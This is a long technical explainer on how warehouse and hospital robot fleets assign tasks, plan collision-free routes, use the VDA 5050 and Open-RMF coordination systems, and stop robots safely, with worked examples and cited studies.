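subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every task *j*, and Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every robot *i*.

The constraints require each task to have exactly one robot and each robot to have exactly one task. If the numbers of tasks and robots differ, some tasks or robots are left unassigned.

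Suppose a small warehouse has three specialist robots and three tasks of equal priority. R1 and R2 are carriers, and R3 is a slow mobile arm with a blade.

| | T1: carry a shelf unit | T2: fetch a tote | T3: cut open a carton |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| R2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The best assignment sends R1 to T2, R2 to T1 and R3 to T3, for a total of 8 + 8 + 6 = 22. R1 is the best robot for T1, but R2 gets that task because it is almost as good at T1 and nearly useless at T2. A supervisor who checked each task separately might take this for a mistake.

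### Central and greedy assignment

In central assignment, every robot reports its value for each task to one computer, which finds the best combination and sends out the orders. The classic Hungarian method does this without trying every combination. For *m* robots and *n* tasks, its running time grows in proportion to *mn*², so doubling both numbers makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Gerkey and Matarić solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III processor. The number of messages grows with the square of the fleet's size, but Gerkey and Matarić still consider a central calculation the likely best choice below about 200 robots.

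The assignment is the best possible for the values the computer has. If R2's values never arrive, the computer has only two rows, so it sends R1 to T1 and R3 to T3 for a total of 15, and no robot fetches the tote. If a robot breaks down, the computer deletes its row and calculates again. Losing the computer is worse, because then no robot gets new orders.

Some systems avoid this weakness by having every robot broadcast its values and run the same calculation, as robot football teams do to swap roles during a match. The robots agree only if they all start from the same table. Suppose only R1 misses R2's broadcast. R1 then calculates that it should take T1, while R2, which has the full table, calculates that R2 should. Both drive to the same shelf unit, and no robot fetches the tote. Testing either robot on its own would not reveal a fault.

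Greedy assignment picks the robot-task pair with the highest value in the table, then repeats with the remaining robots and tasks. In the example, it gives T1 to R1 for 9 and T3 to R3 for 6. R2 then has to take T2 for 1, and the total is 16. A greedy total is always at least half of the optimum, because each chosen pair can block at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task, and neither can be worth more than the chosen pair.

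The guarantee is weaker when tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't swap afterwards. Suppose T1 arrives first and goes to R1. T2 then goes to R3, because its 2 is higher than R2's 1. When T3 arrives, a carton needs opening, but R3, the only robot with a blade, is away fetching a tote. T3 goes to R2, and the total is 11. If the same tasks arrive in the opposite order, the same rule gives 22. Gerkey and Matarić report that the greedy rule guarantees a third of the optimum, and that no method can guarantee more without information about future tasks or the ability to reassign robots. A fleet manager could reserve R3 for opening cartons, but it would then stand idle whenever there were none.

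Greedy assignment is also more common than the names of systems suggest. Gerkey and Matarić analysed six well-known designs, which their inventors had described in quite different terms, and found that most used the greedy method or something close to it.

### Auctions

An auction divides the calculation among the robots. In the version that finds the optimum, each task has a price, and each robot chooses the task that gives it the most profit, which is the task's value to that robot minus its price. All prices start at zero, so R1 and R2 both choose T1, while R3 chooses T3. Competition raises the price of T1. At a price of 2, T1 would give R1 a profit of 7, but T2 would still give it 8, so R1 switches. R2 stays with T1 for a profit of 6. Each robot has now chosen a different task, so the auction ends, with the same assignment as the Hungarian method.

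The final prices also make the result easy to check. The robots' profits (8, 6 and 6) and the tasks' prices (2, 0 and 0) add up to 22. For every robot and task in the table, the robot's profit plus the task's price is at least as large as the robot's value at that task, so no assignment can be worth more than 22. A separate monitor could confirm this by addition without relying on the auction software, although it would still rely on the values being correct.

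Such auctions usually need far fewer messages than central assignment but take longer to compute. Many practical systems use a simpler auction, in which an auctioneer announces one task at a time, each robot bids its value for the task, and the highest bidder gets it. This is the greedy method, with its weaker guarantee. In *Behavior Tree Capabilities for Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation with Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Heppner, Oberacker and colleagues (2024) let any robot act as auctioneer, so no single machine is essential for allocating work. They tested this in a simulated search for contaminated objects with three different robots.

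The effect of a lost message depends on which message it is. If the best bid is lost, a less suitable robot wins. If the award is lost, the winner never starts. A lost acknowledgement is more awkward, because the winner starts work without the auctioneer knowing. When this happened in the experiments in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020), the auctioneer also visited the location, so two robots did the same task. Such duplication only wastes time if the robots are photographing a shelf, but it matters more if each pours out a litre of cleaning fluid.

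Otte and colleagues compared six auction methods in simulation and on real quadcopters, over networks that ranged from perfect to useless. Many of the methods performed about equally well on a perfect network but degraded differently as it got worse, so the best choice depended on the network's quality. Announcing earlier winners again in later rounds easily improved performance. The auctioneer also needs a time limit after which it offers a task again, in case the winning robot breaks down.

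### Auctions without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer altogether. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot starts with its own values and a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task. It then repeats these steps:

1. It builds a bundle of tasks for itself. Each time, it adds the task that would increase its own total most, as long as its bid beats the highest one on its list.
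2. It exchanges lists with the robots in range, and all of them keep the higher bids.
3. If another robot has outbid it, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it had calculated the later bids on the assumption that it would do the earlier task.

The process ends when the robots' lists agree and no robot changes its bundle. Suppose each robot in the example may do two tasks, one after the other, and the values add up. R1 bids 9 for T1 and 8 for T2, and wins both because R2 bids only 8 and 1. R3 keeps T3. The total is 23, one more than before, but R1 now has two tasks and R2 has none. Whether this is better depends on the objective. Aziz and colleagues explain that a planner may minimise the total cost, the average cost or the largest cost for any one robot, and that these objectives can favour different assignments.

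If each robot may do only one task, the method gives the greedy result of 16. Choi and colleagues proved that the robots settle on an assignment without conflicts whose total is at least half the optimum. Both guarantees require that adding a task to a bundle never makes another task more valuable. This often isn't the case in a warehouse, where a job in bay 4 becomes more valuable to a carrier that already has one in bay 3. Without this condition, the robots may never settle on an assignment.

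A lost message usually just delays agreement, because the robots exchange their lists repeatedly. During the delay, two robots may both treat a task as theirs. If the network splits, each half may agree on its own winner for the same task. When a robot disappears, its name stays beside its tasks on the other robots' lists, so no robot does them until an additional rule clears the entries. Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019) point out in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* that developers of most coordination algorithms assume perfect communication, which practical wireless networks don't provide.

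### What a zero in the table means

If R3 breaks down, R1 and R2 can still do T2 and T1 for a total of 16, but neither can cut open the carton. No assignment algorithm can fix this, because both robots have a zero in that column.

Suppose three generalists, each worth 5 at every task, replace the specialists. Any assignment then gives 15, whether or not the software is greedy and whatever order the tasks arrive in, but this is well below the specialists' 22. If one generalist breaks down, the other two can cover any two tasks for a total of 10, and one of them can do the third task later. Even without R3, the specialists have a higher total than three working generalists, so a supervisor who watched only the total would think the damaged fleet was doing well while unopened cartons piled up.

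Roboticists often cite resilience as a reason to use teams. *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness to failures among the advantages of replacing one "omnipotent" robot with several less powerful ones. The team as a whole is more robust, but a given task is protected from a robot's failure only if another robot can do it.

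The same zeros also limit harm. R1 and R2 have no blade, so neither can cut anyone, even if its controller fails or an intruder takes it over. All three generalists can use a blade, so a fault in any of them could injure someone. The total for each column is therefore both the number of robots that can replace one another and the number that could misuse the ability. A company can choose this number separately for each task. It might buy a second cutting robot but leave the carriers without blades, or let cartons wait until a person arrives.

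But a zero limits harm only if the robot is physically unable to do the task. In Gerkey and Matarić's definition, a zero can also mean that the task would use more resources than the result is worth. A carrier at the far end of the building might have a zero for T1 although it could carry the shelf unit. A humanoid might have a zero for T3 because nobody has trained it to open cartons, but its hand could still grip a knife. A supervisor therefore needs separate records of what a robot's body can do, what its controller can do reliably and what is worth doing now.

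A zero also doesn't always stop the software from assigning the task. The constraints in the basic problem require a robot for every task, however low the value. If R3 is still running but its blade has broken, its row becomes (0, 2, 0). The optimal assignment then has a total value of 16 and still sends R3 to cut open the carton. Designers have to rule out such pairs separately, for instance by fixing *x*ᵢⱼ at 0 and allowing the task to remain undone. Heppner and colleagues attach preconditions to each robot's method of doing a task, and if the preconditions don't hold, the method fails before its first step.

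### When the values are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the values in the table are correct, and someone has to supply those values. If a damaged wheel has reduced R2's true value at T1 from 8 to 1 but the software still uses the old number, the supposedly optimal assignment is worth 8 + 1 + 6 = 15, less than the greedy result of 16.

Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, tested how much the choice of robot depends on how software calculates these values. They generated descriptions of six kinds of construction robot, including cranes and bricklayers, and compared ten fixed formulas and two methods based on a language model. The formulas chose the same robot only 43.2% of the time for lifting, where a crane is the obvious choice, and 18.5% of the time for bricklaying. Adding more kinds of robot improved the best available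 match, but increasing the number of robots made the formulas less likely to choose the same one. These results favour fleets with one clear specialist for each job, at least where people want predictable assignments.

Weiner and Korpan then introduced errors of up to 20% into the robots' profiles. This changed the top choice of robot for 10% to 35% of tasks, depending on the formula. The formula with the most stable choices was also the strictest, and it gave every robot a zero for every assembly task, so some of its stability may come from breaking ties the same way each time.

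In every test, giving a robot an ability that the task didn't need lowered its score on cosine similarity, the measure that can match requests to services in Drexler's model. Two other measures of general similarity had the same fault. A planner that used any of these measures would penalise a generalist for its extra abilities even if it could do the job well. Formulas that check only whether a robot meets the requirements didn't have this fault.

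The language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was less consistent. When it scored each ability separately, two runs on identical input chose the same robot 62.2% of the time. Rewording the task descriptions reduced agreement with the original choices to 40.0%. Weiner and Korpan had no data on how well robots performed these tasks, so they can show how much the choice depends on the method but not which method is right.

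Even a correct value goes out of date when a part wears out or conditions change. In *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Notomista, Mayya and colleagues (2021) record a robot's features, such as wheels or a camera, separately from the capabilities they support. Several sets of features may support the same capability. If a camera fails, the software can work out whether another sensor still allows the robot to navigate, and change only the affected values. In strong wind, it can treat propellers as unsuitable for transport and give the work to robots on the ground. When a capability's value drops to zero, a supervisor can also trace the change to a particular part. The method depends on someone or something noticing the fault.

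Fu and colleagues instead plan for uncertainty in advance. They represent each ability as a range of possible values with probabilities, and reduce the expected shortfall in the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose a task requires a robot to lift 40 kg, and one robot can lift 50 kg on nine days out of ten but only 20 kg on the tenth, when its battery is weak. Its average of 47 kg looks sufficient, but in the worst tenth of cases it falls 20 kg short. Adding a second robot of the same kind removes this shortfall, since the two can lift 40 kg together even if both batteries are weak. However, the second robot then can't do other work. Fu and colleagues don't revise their plans once the mission starts.

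Plans can also change during the work. Calvo and Capitán's software monitors the drones and repairs the schedule when one is late. If a repair isn't possible, or if a robot fails or new tasks arrive, the software calculates a new plan. This keeps the mission going, but a person who approved a schedule in the morning may be supervising a different one by noon. A sensible rule would let the software repair delays on its own but require approval before it assigns a robot a kind of task that robot didn't have in the approved plan.

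A wrong value for a specialist such as R3 mainly affects the work that depends on that robot. But if a software update makes all three generalists worse at opening cartons, their values in that column can all drop from five to zero at once, and the backup they appeared to provide disappears.

### Reading an allocation record

A good allocation record contains the task, the time, the robots that the software considered, their predicted values, the robot it chose and any later change. A supervisor can then see that R3 got T3 because no other robot could do it, or that two robots accepted the same task. Comparing the predicted values with the results over several weeks would also reveal a robot that regularly does worse than its entry in the table. Specialists make unusual orders easier to notice, because if R1 gets T3, something is wrong. With three identical generalists, all six possible assignments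 are worth the same, so the record can't help explain why a robot got a particular task.

The single number for each pair leaves out a lot. Gerkey and Matarić give the example of a robot with quality 20 and cost 10 and another with quality 15 and cost 5. Both have a value of 10, so the software ranks them equally, but a supervisor might care very much which one is chosen if lower quality means more dropped jars. Anything the designers left out of the calculation, such as how many people are in the aisle, doesn't affect the choice. Gerkey and Matarić warn that such omissions can have catastrophic effects.

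The record may not show how a robot will do its task either. In the system of Heppner and colleagues, a mission plan contains abstract steps such as opening a door, and the software chooses the sequence of actions only when the mission reaches that step, so a person can't learn it by reading the plan beforehand. After one robot finishes a step at another's request, the software deletes the temporary instructions from the robot that helped, so an investigator would need a separate log. When the robots run an auction among themselves, there may be no central record, because each robot keeps its own list and the lists differ until the robots agree.

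People can take part in such an auction. Guillet, Grand and colleagues extended the consensus-based bundle algorithm so that one participant can bid on behalf of another. The same algorithm can then handle anything from fully decentralised allocation to full human control, although they tested this only in simulation. A supervisor could use it to keep R3 near the cartons or to take a task away from a robot that was behaving oddly. The record would need to include who made each bid, or an investigator might mistake a person's decision for a high value that the robot had calculated.

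The most important omission from the assignment record is why someone ordered the job. If a planner has robots store bleach beside ammonia, the record contains only two ordinary transport tasks, each assigned efficiently to a suitable carrier robot. An intruder could hide a harmful job in the same way, by dividing it into tasks that look harmless separately. To show which tasks belong together, the software would have to link each one to the original order and to the person or program that issued it.

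## How a warehouse fleet shares its floor

After software assigns tasks to the carriers R1 and R2, both have to cross the same floor. Checking each route separately doesn't help much, because two routes that are each sensible can still send the robots into the same aisle from opposite ends. Generalist robots that share a floor have this problem too.

### Finding routes that don't collide

Roboticists call the problem multi-agent path finding. They represent the floor as a graph of places and the connections between them. Each robot has a start and a goal. Time advances in equal steps, and at each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring place or waits. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) counts a set of paths as a solution only if no two robots occupy the same place or swap places along a connection in the same step. The best solution has the lowest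 total number of steps across all robots.

Some planners also forbid a robot from entering a place that another robot occupied one step earlier, a move that *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) lists as a "following conflict". This keeps a gap behind every robot, which is useful because real machines don't all start moving at the same instant.

A planner can record routes in a reservation table, which lists which robot will occupy which place at each step. In prioritised planning, the planner puts the robots in order and plans one route at a time, and each new route has to avoid the reservations already in the table. This is fast because each robot needs only one search, but a robot early in the order never makes way for a later one.

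Conflict-based search first plans the shortest route for each robot as if the others weren't there. When two routes conflict, the software makes two copies of the plan and constrains a different one of the two robots in each. *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) describes this constraint as forbidding the robot from entering the place, or making the move, at the time of the conflict. The software then replans the constrained robot's route in each copy. It always continues with the copy that has the shortest total route length, so the first one it selects that has no conflicts is the best possible plan. However, the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts.

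### A corridor with one passing bay

Suppose a corridor is five squares long, with a bay beside square 3 that has room for one robot. R1 has to get from square 1 to square 5, and R2 has to get from square 5 to square 1. Either robot alone would need four steps.

If each robot follows its own route and stops only when something is in front of it, R1 might reach square 3 first and meet R2 on square 4. R1 can't move until R2 leaves square 4, and R2 can't move until R1 leaves square 3. This cycle of waiting is a deadlock, even though neither robot has a fault or has broken a rule. The bay is beside R1, but it isn't on R1's route.

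Prioritised planning fails here too. If R1 plans first, it reserves square 3 for step 2, square 4 for step 3 and square 5 from step 4 onwards. R2 can't reach the bay before R1 is in the way, and it has nowhere else to go. The same thing happens if R2 plans first, so the software finds no solution in either order, although this one exists:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
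| R1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| R2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | bay | 3 | 2 | 1 |

R1 waits for one step on square 2 while R2 pulls into the bay. They arrive after five and six steps, a total of 11, compared with 8 if each had the corridor to itself. Conflict-based search finds this plan, but it first has to rule out every combination totalling 8, 9 or 10, and there are many more of these in a longer corridor. If the planner also forbids following conflicts, the best total rises to 14.

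A deadlock requires four conditions: a square holds only one robot, a waiting robot keeps its square, nothing can force it to leave, and the robots are waiting for each other in a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents or ends the deadlock. A planner can keep each robot out of the corridor until the entire corridor is free, so that no robot holds one part while waiting for another. It can also end an existing deadlock by ordering R1 into the bay.

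One-way aisles prevent robots from meeting head-on. In *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Li and Sun (2023) simulated robots that were encouraged to travel in the same direction along such "highways". This considerably reduced computing time and, at higher densities, significantly reduced deadlocks and rerouting. However, some trips become longer.

In a warehouse, R1 gets a new goal soon after it reaches square 5, so the planner can't work out the whole day's routes in the morning. This continuous version of the problem is called lifelong path finding. Its usual objective is throughput, which *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) defines as the number of goals that robots reach in a given time. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020), a joint project with Amazon Robotics, describes a planner that replans repeatedly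 and resolves only the collisions within a limited time window. It ignores later collisions because new goals will probably have changed the routes by then.

However, the window has to be long enough. A planner that looked only one step ahead could let R2 onto square 3 while R1 stood on square 2. It might then keep both robots waiting indefinitely, because waiting one more step would always seem as good as a detour into the bay.

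### Deadlock, livelock and congestion

A warehouse floor can stall through deadlock, livelock or congestion, and a supervisor can tell which from the records. In a deadlock, robots wait for one another in a closed circle. In a livelock, robots keep moving without getting anywhere, as when R1 and R2 each reverse to let the other pass and then both drive forward again. Their positions change, but their remaining distances to their goals don't shrink over time. In congestion, robots still reach their goals but lose a growing share of their travel time to waiting for other robots.

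Congestion can cancel out the benefit of adding robots. In an idealised one-way loop of 100 squares, a robot may enter a square only if that square was empty one step earlier. Twenty robots can spread out and all move at every step, making 20 moves per step. Fifty robots on alternate squares make 50. But 80 robots leave only 20 gaps, and each gap lets one robot move, so they also make 20. Movement peaks when exactly half the squares are full. A real floor has crossings, turns and robots that stop to load, so it would normally jam with fewer robots.

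Better planning can postpone the decline. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) measured throughput per robot in simulations of layouts from Amazon and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic. On the Symbotic layout, a strong existing planner, RH-PBS, was about as good as the paper's new method, which learns in what order to plan the robots, but the performance of RH-PBS fell significantly as density increased. PIBT, which decides one step at a time, needed the least computing but had clearly lower throughput. Total throughput can rise even as throughput per robot falls, so an operator deciding whether to remove robots needs to measure both.

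In simulation, Li and colleagues ran up to 1,000 robots, enough to fill 38.9% of the otherwise empty squares and leave about 1.6 free squares for each robot. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, describe warehouses with far fewer robots than places they can occupy. They also warn that the standard planning methods work well for simplified robots but are hard to scale once the model includes acceleration and other physical limits.

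### From Kiva to DeepFleet

Kiva Systems, an American company that Amazon bought in 2012, built the first well-known warehouses of this kind. Its robots navigated by floor markers and, like Amazon's carriers today, brought shelf units to people. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a fulfilment centre in Kent where Hercules robots, descended from Kiva's machines, help do the work.

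In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, a set of AI models for coordinating its robots. In the announcement, reproduced in Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025), Amazon promised a 10% improvement in "travel efficiency". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports the number as an estimate. If the improvement means robots complete 10% more trips an hour, the average trip takes about 9% less time, not 10%.

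The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), makes more cautious claims than the announcement. Its models predict what the robots on a floor will do next from their recent positions, headings, loads and goals. Amazon lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications, but the paper says Amazon hopes to use the models beyond simulation "eventually". The paper evaluates how well the models predict traffic but does not measure how much time they save.

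Amazon trained four designs on records from its warehouses and tested them on seven days of traffic from seven floors that the models hadn't seen. Each model simulated the next 60 seconds. One test compared the predicted and actual delay, which Amazon defines as

(*t*ₐ − *t*₀) / *t*ₐ

where *t*ₐ is the actual travel time and *t*₀ is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. In the loop with 80 robots, each robot moves only a quarter of the time, so the delay is 75%. This is a direct measure of emergent behaviour.

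The best model predicted the delay with a relative error of 3.4%. If robots actually lost 20% of their time to delays caused by one another, a forecast with that error would be about 19.3% or 20.7%. Yet the same model's predicted paths were almost 9 metres from the real ones on average, even after Amazon aligned their timing. A supervisor can therefore use such a model to tell when a floor is about to become congested, but its forecasts of individual robots' positions are too inaccurate for preventing collisions.

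The most accurate model was one of the smaller ones, with 97 million parameters. It uses data on only the 30 robots nearest to the one it is predicting, along with nearby markers and objects. Two models that took the whole floor as input had 840 and 900 million parameters and predicted delay less accurately, with errors of 9.6% and 187%. Traffic jams apparently spread through local interactions, which a model can learn from local data. This helps prediction, but it also means that a small disturbance in one aisle can affect traffic elsewhere.

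### What VDA 5050 messages carry

Amazon controls both its robots and its traffic software. A company that buys robots from several makers needs a common interface so that one fleet manager can direct them all. The most developed is VDA 5050, from the German car industry association, VDA, and the engineering association VDMA. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) released in April, is the first to take account of robots that plan their own routes.

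As VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) explains, the messages travel over a wireless network through a broker, a program that passes them on. The main ones are:

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Fleet manager | Places to visit, connections between them, and actions such as lifting a load |
| Instant action | Fleet manager | Commands to carry out immediately, such as pause or cancel |
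| State | Robot | Progress, load, errors and requests for permission |
| Connection | Broker or robot | Whether the robot is still in contact |
| Factsheet | Robot | Size, abilities and the kinds of zone it can handle |
| Zone set | Fleet manager | Areas with their own rules, such as a speed limit |
| Response | Fleet manager | Permission granted, queued, rejected or revoked |

An order divides the route into a "base", which the robot may drive now, and a "horizon", which the fleet manager plans to release later. The robot must stop at the end of the base unless it receives an extension. In the corridor, the fleet manager could release R1's route as far as square 2 and R2's route as far as the bay. Once R2 reported that it was in the bay, the manager would release the rest of the corridor to R1.

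The fleet manager can't take back a base it has released. Messages may get lost, so it has to assume that the robot has already driven the route. If it releases square 3 to both robots by mistake, it can only try to cancel an order, which VDA also describes as unreliable. Even when the cancellation arrives, a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable point before stopping.

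A robot that loses contact finishes its base and then stops. If R1 loses contact before it receives its extension, it stays on square 2, and R2 can't get past. If R2 loses contact on its way to the bay, it will probably arrive, but the fleet manager has no report confirming this and should hold R1 back until someone has checked. The broker sends a notice when a connection breaks, and a robot in contact must report its state at least every 30 seconds, so a person can learn fairly quickly that something is wrong.

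The rules for a robot that leaves its route are similarly strict. A robot allowed to drive around obstacles gets a corridor with left and right boundaries. If it crosses one, it must stop and report a critical error. The fleet manager can then send a new order or call a person. If the robot can no longer determine its position, it must stop driving and wait for a person.

VDA lets whoever writes the fleet manager decide which robot has the right of way. The manager must detect and resolve deadlocks, but the interface doesn't specify how. VDA also warns that the document isn't a safety standard, so the protective stop on each robot is a separate matter.

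Some limits exist only in the fleet manager. For example, it may keep a wide robot out of a certain aisle by leaving that aisle out of the robot's orders, without sending the robot the restriction itself. By the definition of containment used here, such a restriction doesn't contain the robot if the manager is wrong. A blocked zone is better because the robot stores it and must stay out even if an order sends it there. But some robots can't process zones, and the fleet manager also distributes the zones, so an intruder who controlled the manager could remove them.

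Human intervention creates another gap. A robot needs permission to enter a "release" zone, which a company might use to admit one robot at a time. If a person takes over a robot's controls inside the zone, a mode VDA calls "intervened", the robot withdraws its request while still in the zone. A fleet manager that relied only on requests would then treat the zone as empty, but VDA notes that the manager can keep tracking the robot's position before it lets others in.

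### Who gives way in Open-RMF

VDA 5050 assumes that one fleet manager is in charge. Hospitals often have several, because each supplier runs its own. Open-RMF, an open-source system for sites with several fleet managers, began in 2018 with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Health. According to the *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*, organisations have since tried or deployed it in hospitals, airports, malls, hotels and libraries.

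OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes a shared traffic schedule, a database to which every fleet manager reports its robots' planned routes and times. If the schedule detects a future conflict, the fleet managers involved propose new routes that accommodate one another, and a separate program called the judge picks a combination. The procedure is similar to conflict-based search, except that different companies' software does the searching.

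The default judge gives no vehicle priority. It chooses the combination with the least total delay, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the corridor, either robot could use the bay under this rule, since the total is 11 either way. If R2 were carrying urgent medicine and R1 were carrying laundry, the hospital would want R1 to pull aside, and it would have to install a judge that gave urgent deliveries priority. An urgent robot can also post a conflicting route to force a new negotiation.

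Open-RMF's control over a robot depends on what the robot's maker allows. With full control, it can send the robot into the bay. With "traffic light" control, it can pause the robot but not reroute it, so the best it can do is hold the robot outside the corridor. *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation* explains that a late pause may leave the robot blocking the passage, while an early one may leave it obstructing another robot that has to leave first. A "read only" fleet reports its routes but accepts no commands. Other robots can avoid one such fleet, but if two share a space, there may be no robot that can give way, so OSRF permits at most one.

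When the negotiation fails, the robots keep moving. The user alex-roba pointed this out in *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns* and wanted every robot involved to stop instead. The developer mxgrey replied in February 2025 that the behaviour was deliberate. Robot makers had given assurances that their machines could avoid collisions, and stopping one robot might delay many others. The developers also expected the robots to resolve some conflicts using their own sensors.

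Experience changed their minds. Mxgrey wrote that robots often have blind spots or react late, and that dangerous collisions can occur even after an emergency stop has triggered. Robots could resolve conflicts themselves only where they had plenty of room. Letting them drive up to each other also made negotiation harder, because a solution is easiest to find while they are still far apart. These are one developer's observations, without accident figures, but Mxgrey had defended the opposite design and had seen it in use.

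The team is rewriting the negotiation system because the old assumptions are so deeply embedded in it. Meanwhile, installers can mark difficult areas as "mutex groups", which admit one robot at a time. This works the same way as reserving the whole corridor and reduces capacity by the same amount.

Traffic software also can't manage robots it isn't tracking. In *Dispenser + `is_holding_point` to avoid 2 robots ending up in Delivery waypoint?*, royito55 describes a robot that left the mapped lanes at a coffee bar to position itself precisely for receiving an object. The schedule showed the place as free, so Open-RMF sent a second robot there. Generalists would probably leave the lanes more often than carriers, since reaching into a shelf or walking round a pallet involves many small movements that don't fit a graph of lanes.

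### When the traffic system fails

A dashboard that displays only robot faults can show no problems while every robot is stuck waiting for another. VDA's predefined errors include a lost position and an unreachable destination but not deadlock, and a robot whose request is in the queue is working correctly. Only software that compares the robots can detect that they are waiting for one another. The fleet manager or traffic schedule is therefore the best place to monitor the floor, and an alarm there could identify the robots involved and where the deadlock formed.

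The same software is a single point of failure, though the effects of losing it vary by system. Under VDA 5050, if the fleet manager stops working, every robot continues to the end of its base and halts. This limits how far a robot can travel unsupervised, but it can leave robots stopped in doorways and aisles.

Open-RMF has the opposite default. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over*, JGUO006 deliberately shut down the schedule and then its backup, and the robots kept working and accepted new tasks. Mxgrey confirmed that the developers had intended this, so that a brief failure wouldn't stop every robot. But without the schedule, the robots can't plan around one another or identify the other robot in a conflict. Someone who monitored only the number of completed tasks might not notice the failure until two robots met in a corridor.

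A backup for the schedule helps only if the two don't fail for the same reason. In the discussion *Highy available open-rmf and adapters* (cwrx777, 2021), mxgrey called the schedule a "critical single-point-of-failure component". Once a backup takes over, the operators have to start a new one. A program could do this automatically, but if the schedule and its backups run on one computer, they all become unreachable when it loses its network connection.

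Even one broken robot needs a person to step in. Open-RMF can reassign the robot's queued tasks, but not a task that has already begun, because it has no information on whether the load is replaceable or whether someone can move it to another machine. *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* (alex-roba, 2025) explains that a robot taken out of service keeps its claim on a mutex group, so other robots stay out of that area until an operator releases it by hand. This is safe for the robots, but a carrier that breaks down in the only corridor to the loading bay can also stop the work of machines that have no fault.

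An intruder has even more reason than a supervisor to care about the traffic system. VDA leaves message security to whoever sets up the broker, and notes that a robot can't verify who sent an instant action. Anyone who could send such messages might pause carriers in a busy aisle, causing delays that spread from there.

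## How a robot is stopped and kept within limits

A faulty fleet manager can send a carrier into an aisle where someone is working, and an intruder can do it on purpose. The carrier should still stop before it hits anyone. Safety engineers assume that the ordinary controller will sometimes be wrong, so they leave stopping to a separate, much simpler system. This works well for machines that are harmless once the power is off, but a humanoid can still be dangerous without power.

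### From the scanner to the brakes

Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf in front of the carrier R1. A laser scanner on R1 sweeps a beam across the floor many times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When the scanner detects a leg inside the protective zone, it switches off two signals, each on its own wire. In response, a safety controller, a small computer that runs only safety functions, cuts power to the motors, and the brakes close. On many machines, springs close the brakes unless electricity holds them open, so a dead battery also stops the machine.

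This stop does not depend on R1's ordinary controller, which may have misclassified the person as a shadow and still be planning the route to bay 4. The scanner sends its signals only while the zone is clear, so a broken wire stops the robot just as a person in the zone would. If only one signal disappears, the safety controller treats that as a fault and also stops the robot.

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that faults in the control system not lead to hazardous situations. Stop commands must take priority over start commands, and releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. Manufacturers must design hazards out where they can, guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. Emergency stop buttons are a backup because they help only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

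Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on so that the machine can hold its position, which is safe only if something keeps checking that it has not moved.

### What a performance level measures

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously, from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. A dangerous failure means the function wouldn't work if someone needed it. The last column of the table applies the highest failure rate allowed at each level to a fleet of 100 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year.

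| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures in the fleet per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |

Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would have to be in the robot's way before anyone found the fault. But a company that replaces 20 generalists with 100 specialists at the same level should expect five times as many failures, although each may do less damage.

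A performance level (PL) applies to one function, so calling a whole robot "PL d" makes little sense. The rating also doesn't show that the engineers chose the right function. A very reliable scanner can still be mounted too high to detect someone lying on the floor.

### Fences, zones and forces

The simplest way to keep people and robots apart is a fence. Under the EU regulation, fixed guards must open only with tools. Where people go in and out often, a door can have a switch that stops the robot, plus a lock if someone could reach the robot before it stops.

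The same job can have different safety arrangements. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers a robot that attaches fastener collars to aircraft fuselages. The robot could work behind a fence, beside people, with fixed sensors, or as a mobile robot whose safety zone moves with it. All three versions are equally specialised, but the mobile one is much harder to assess because its surroundings keep changing.

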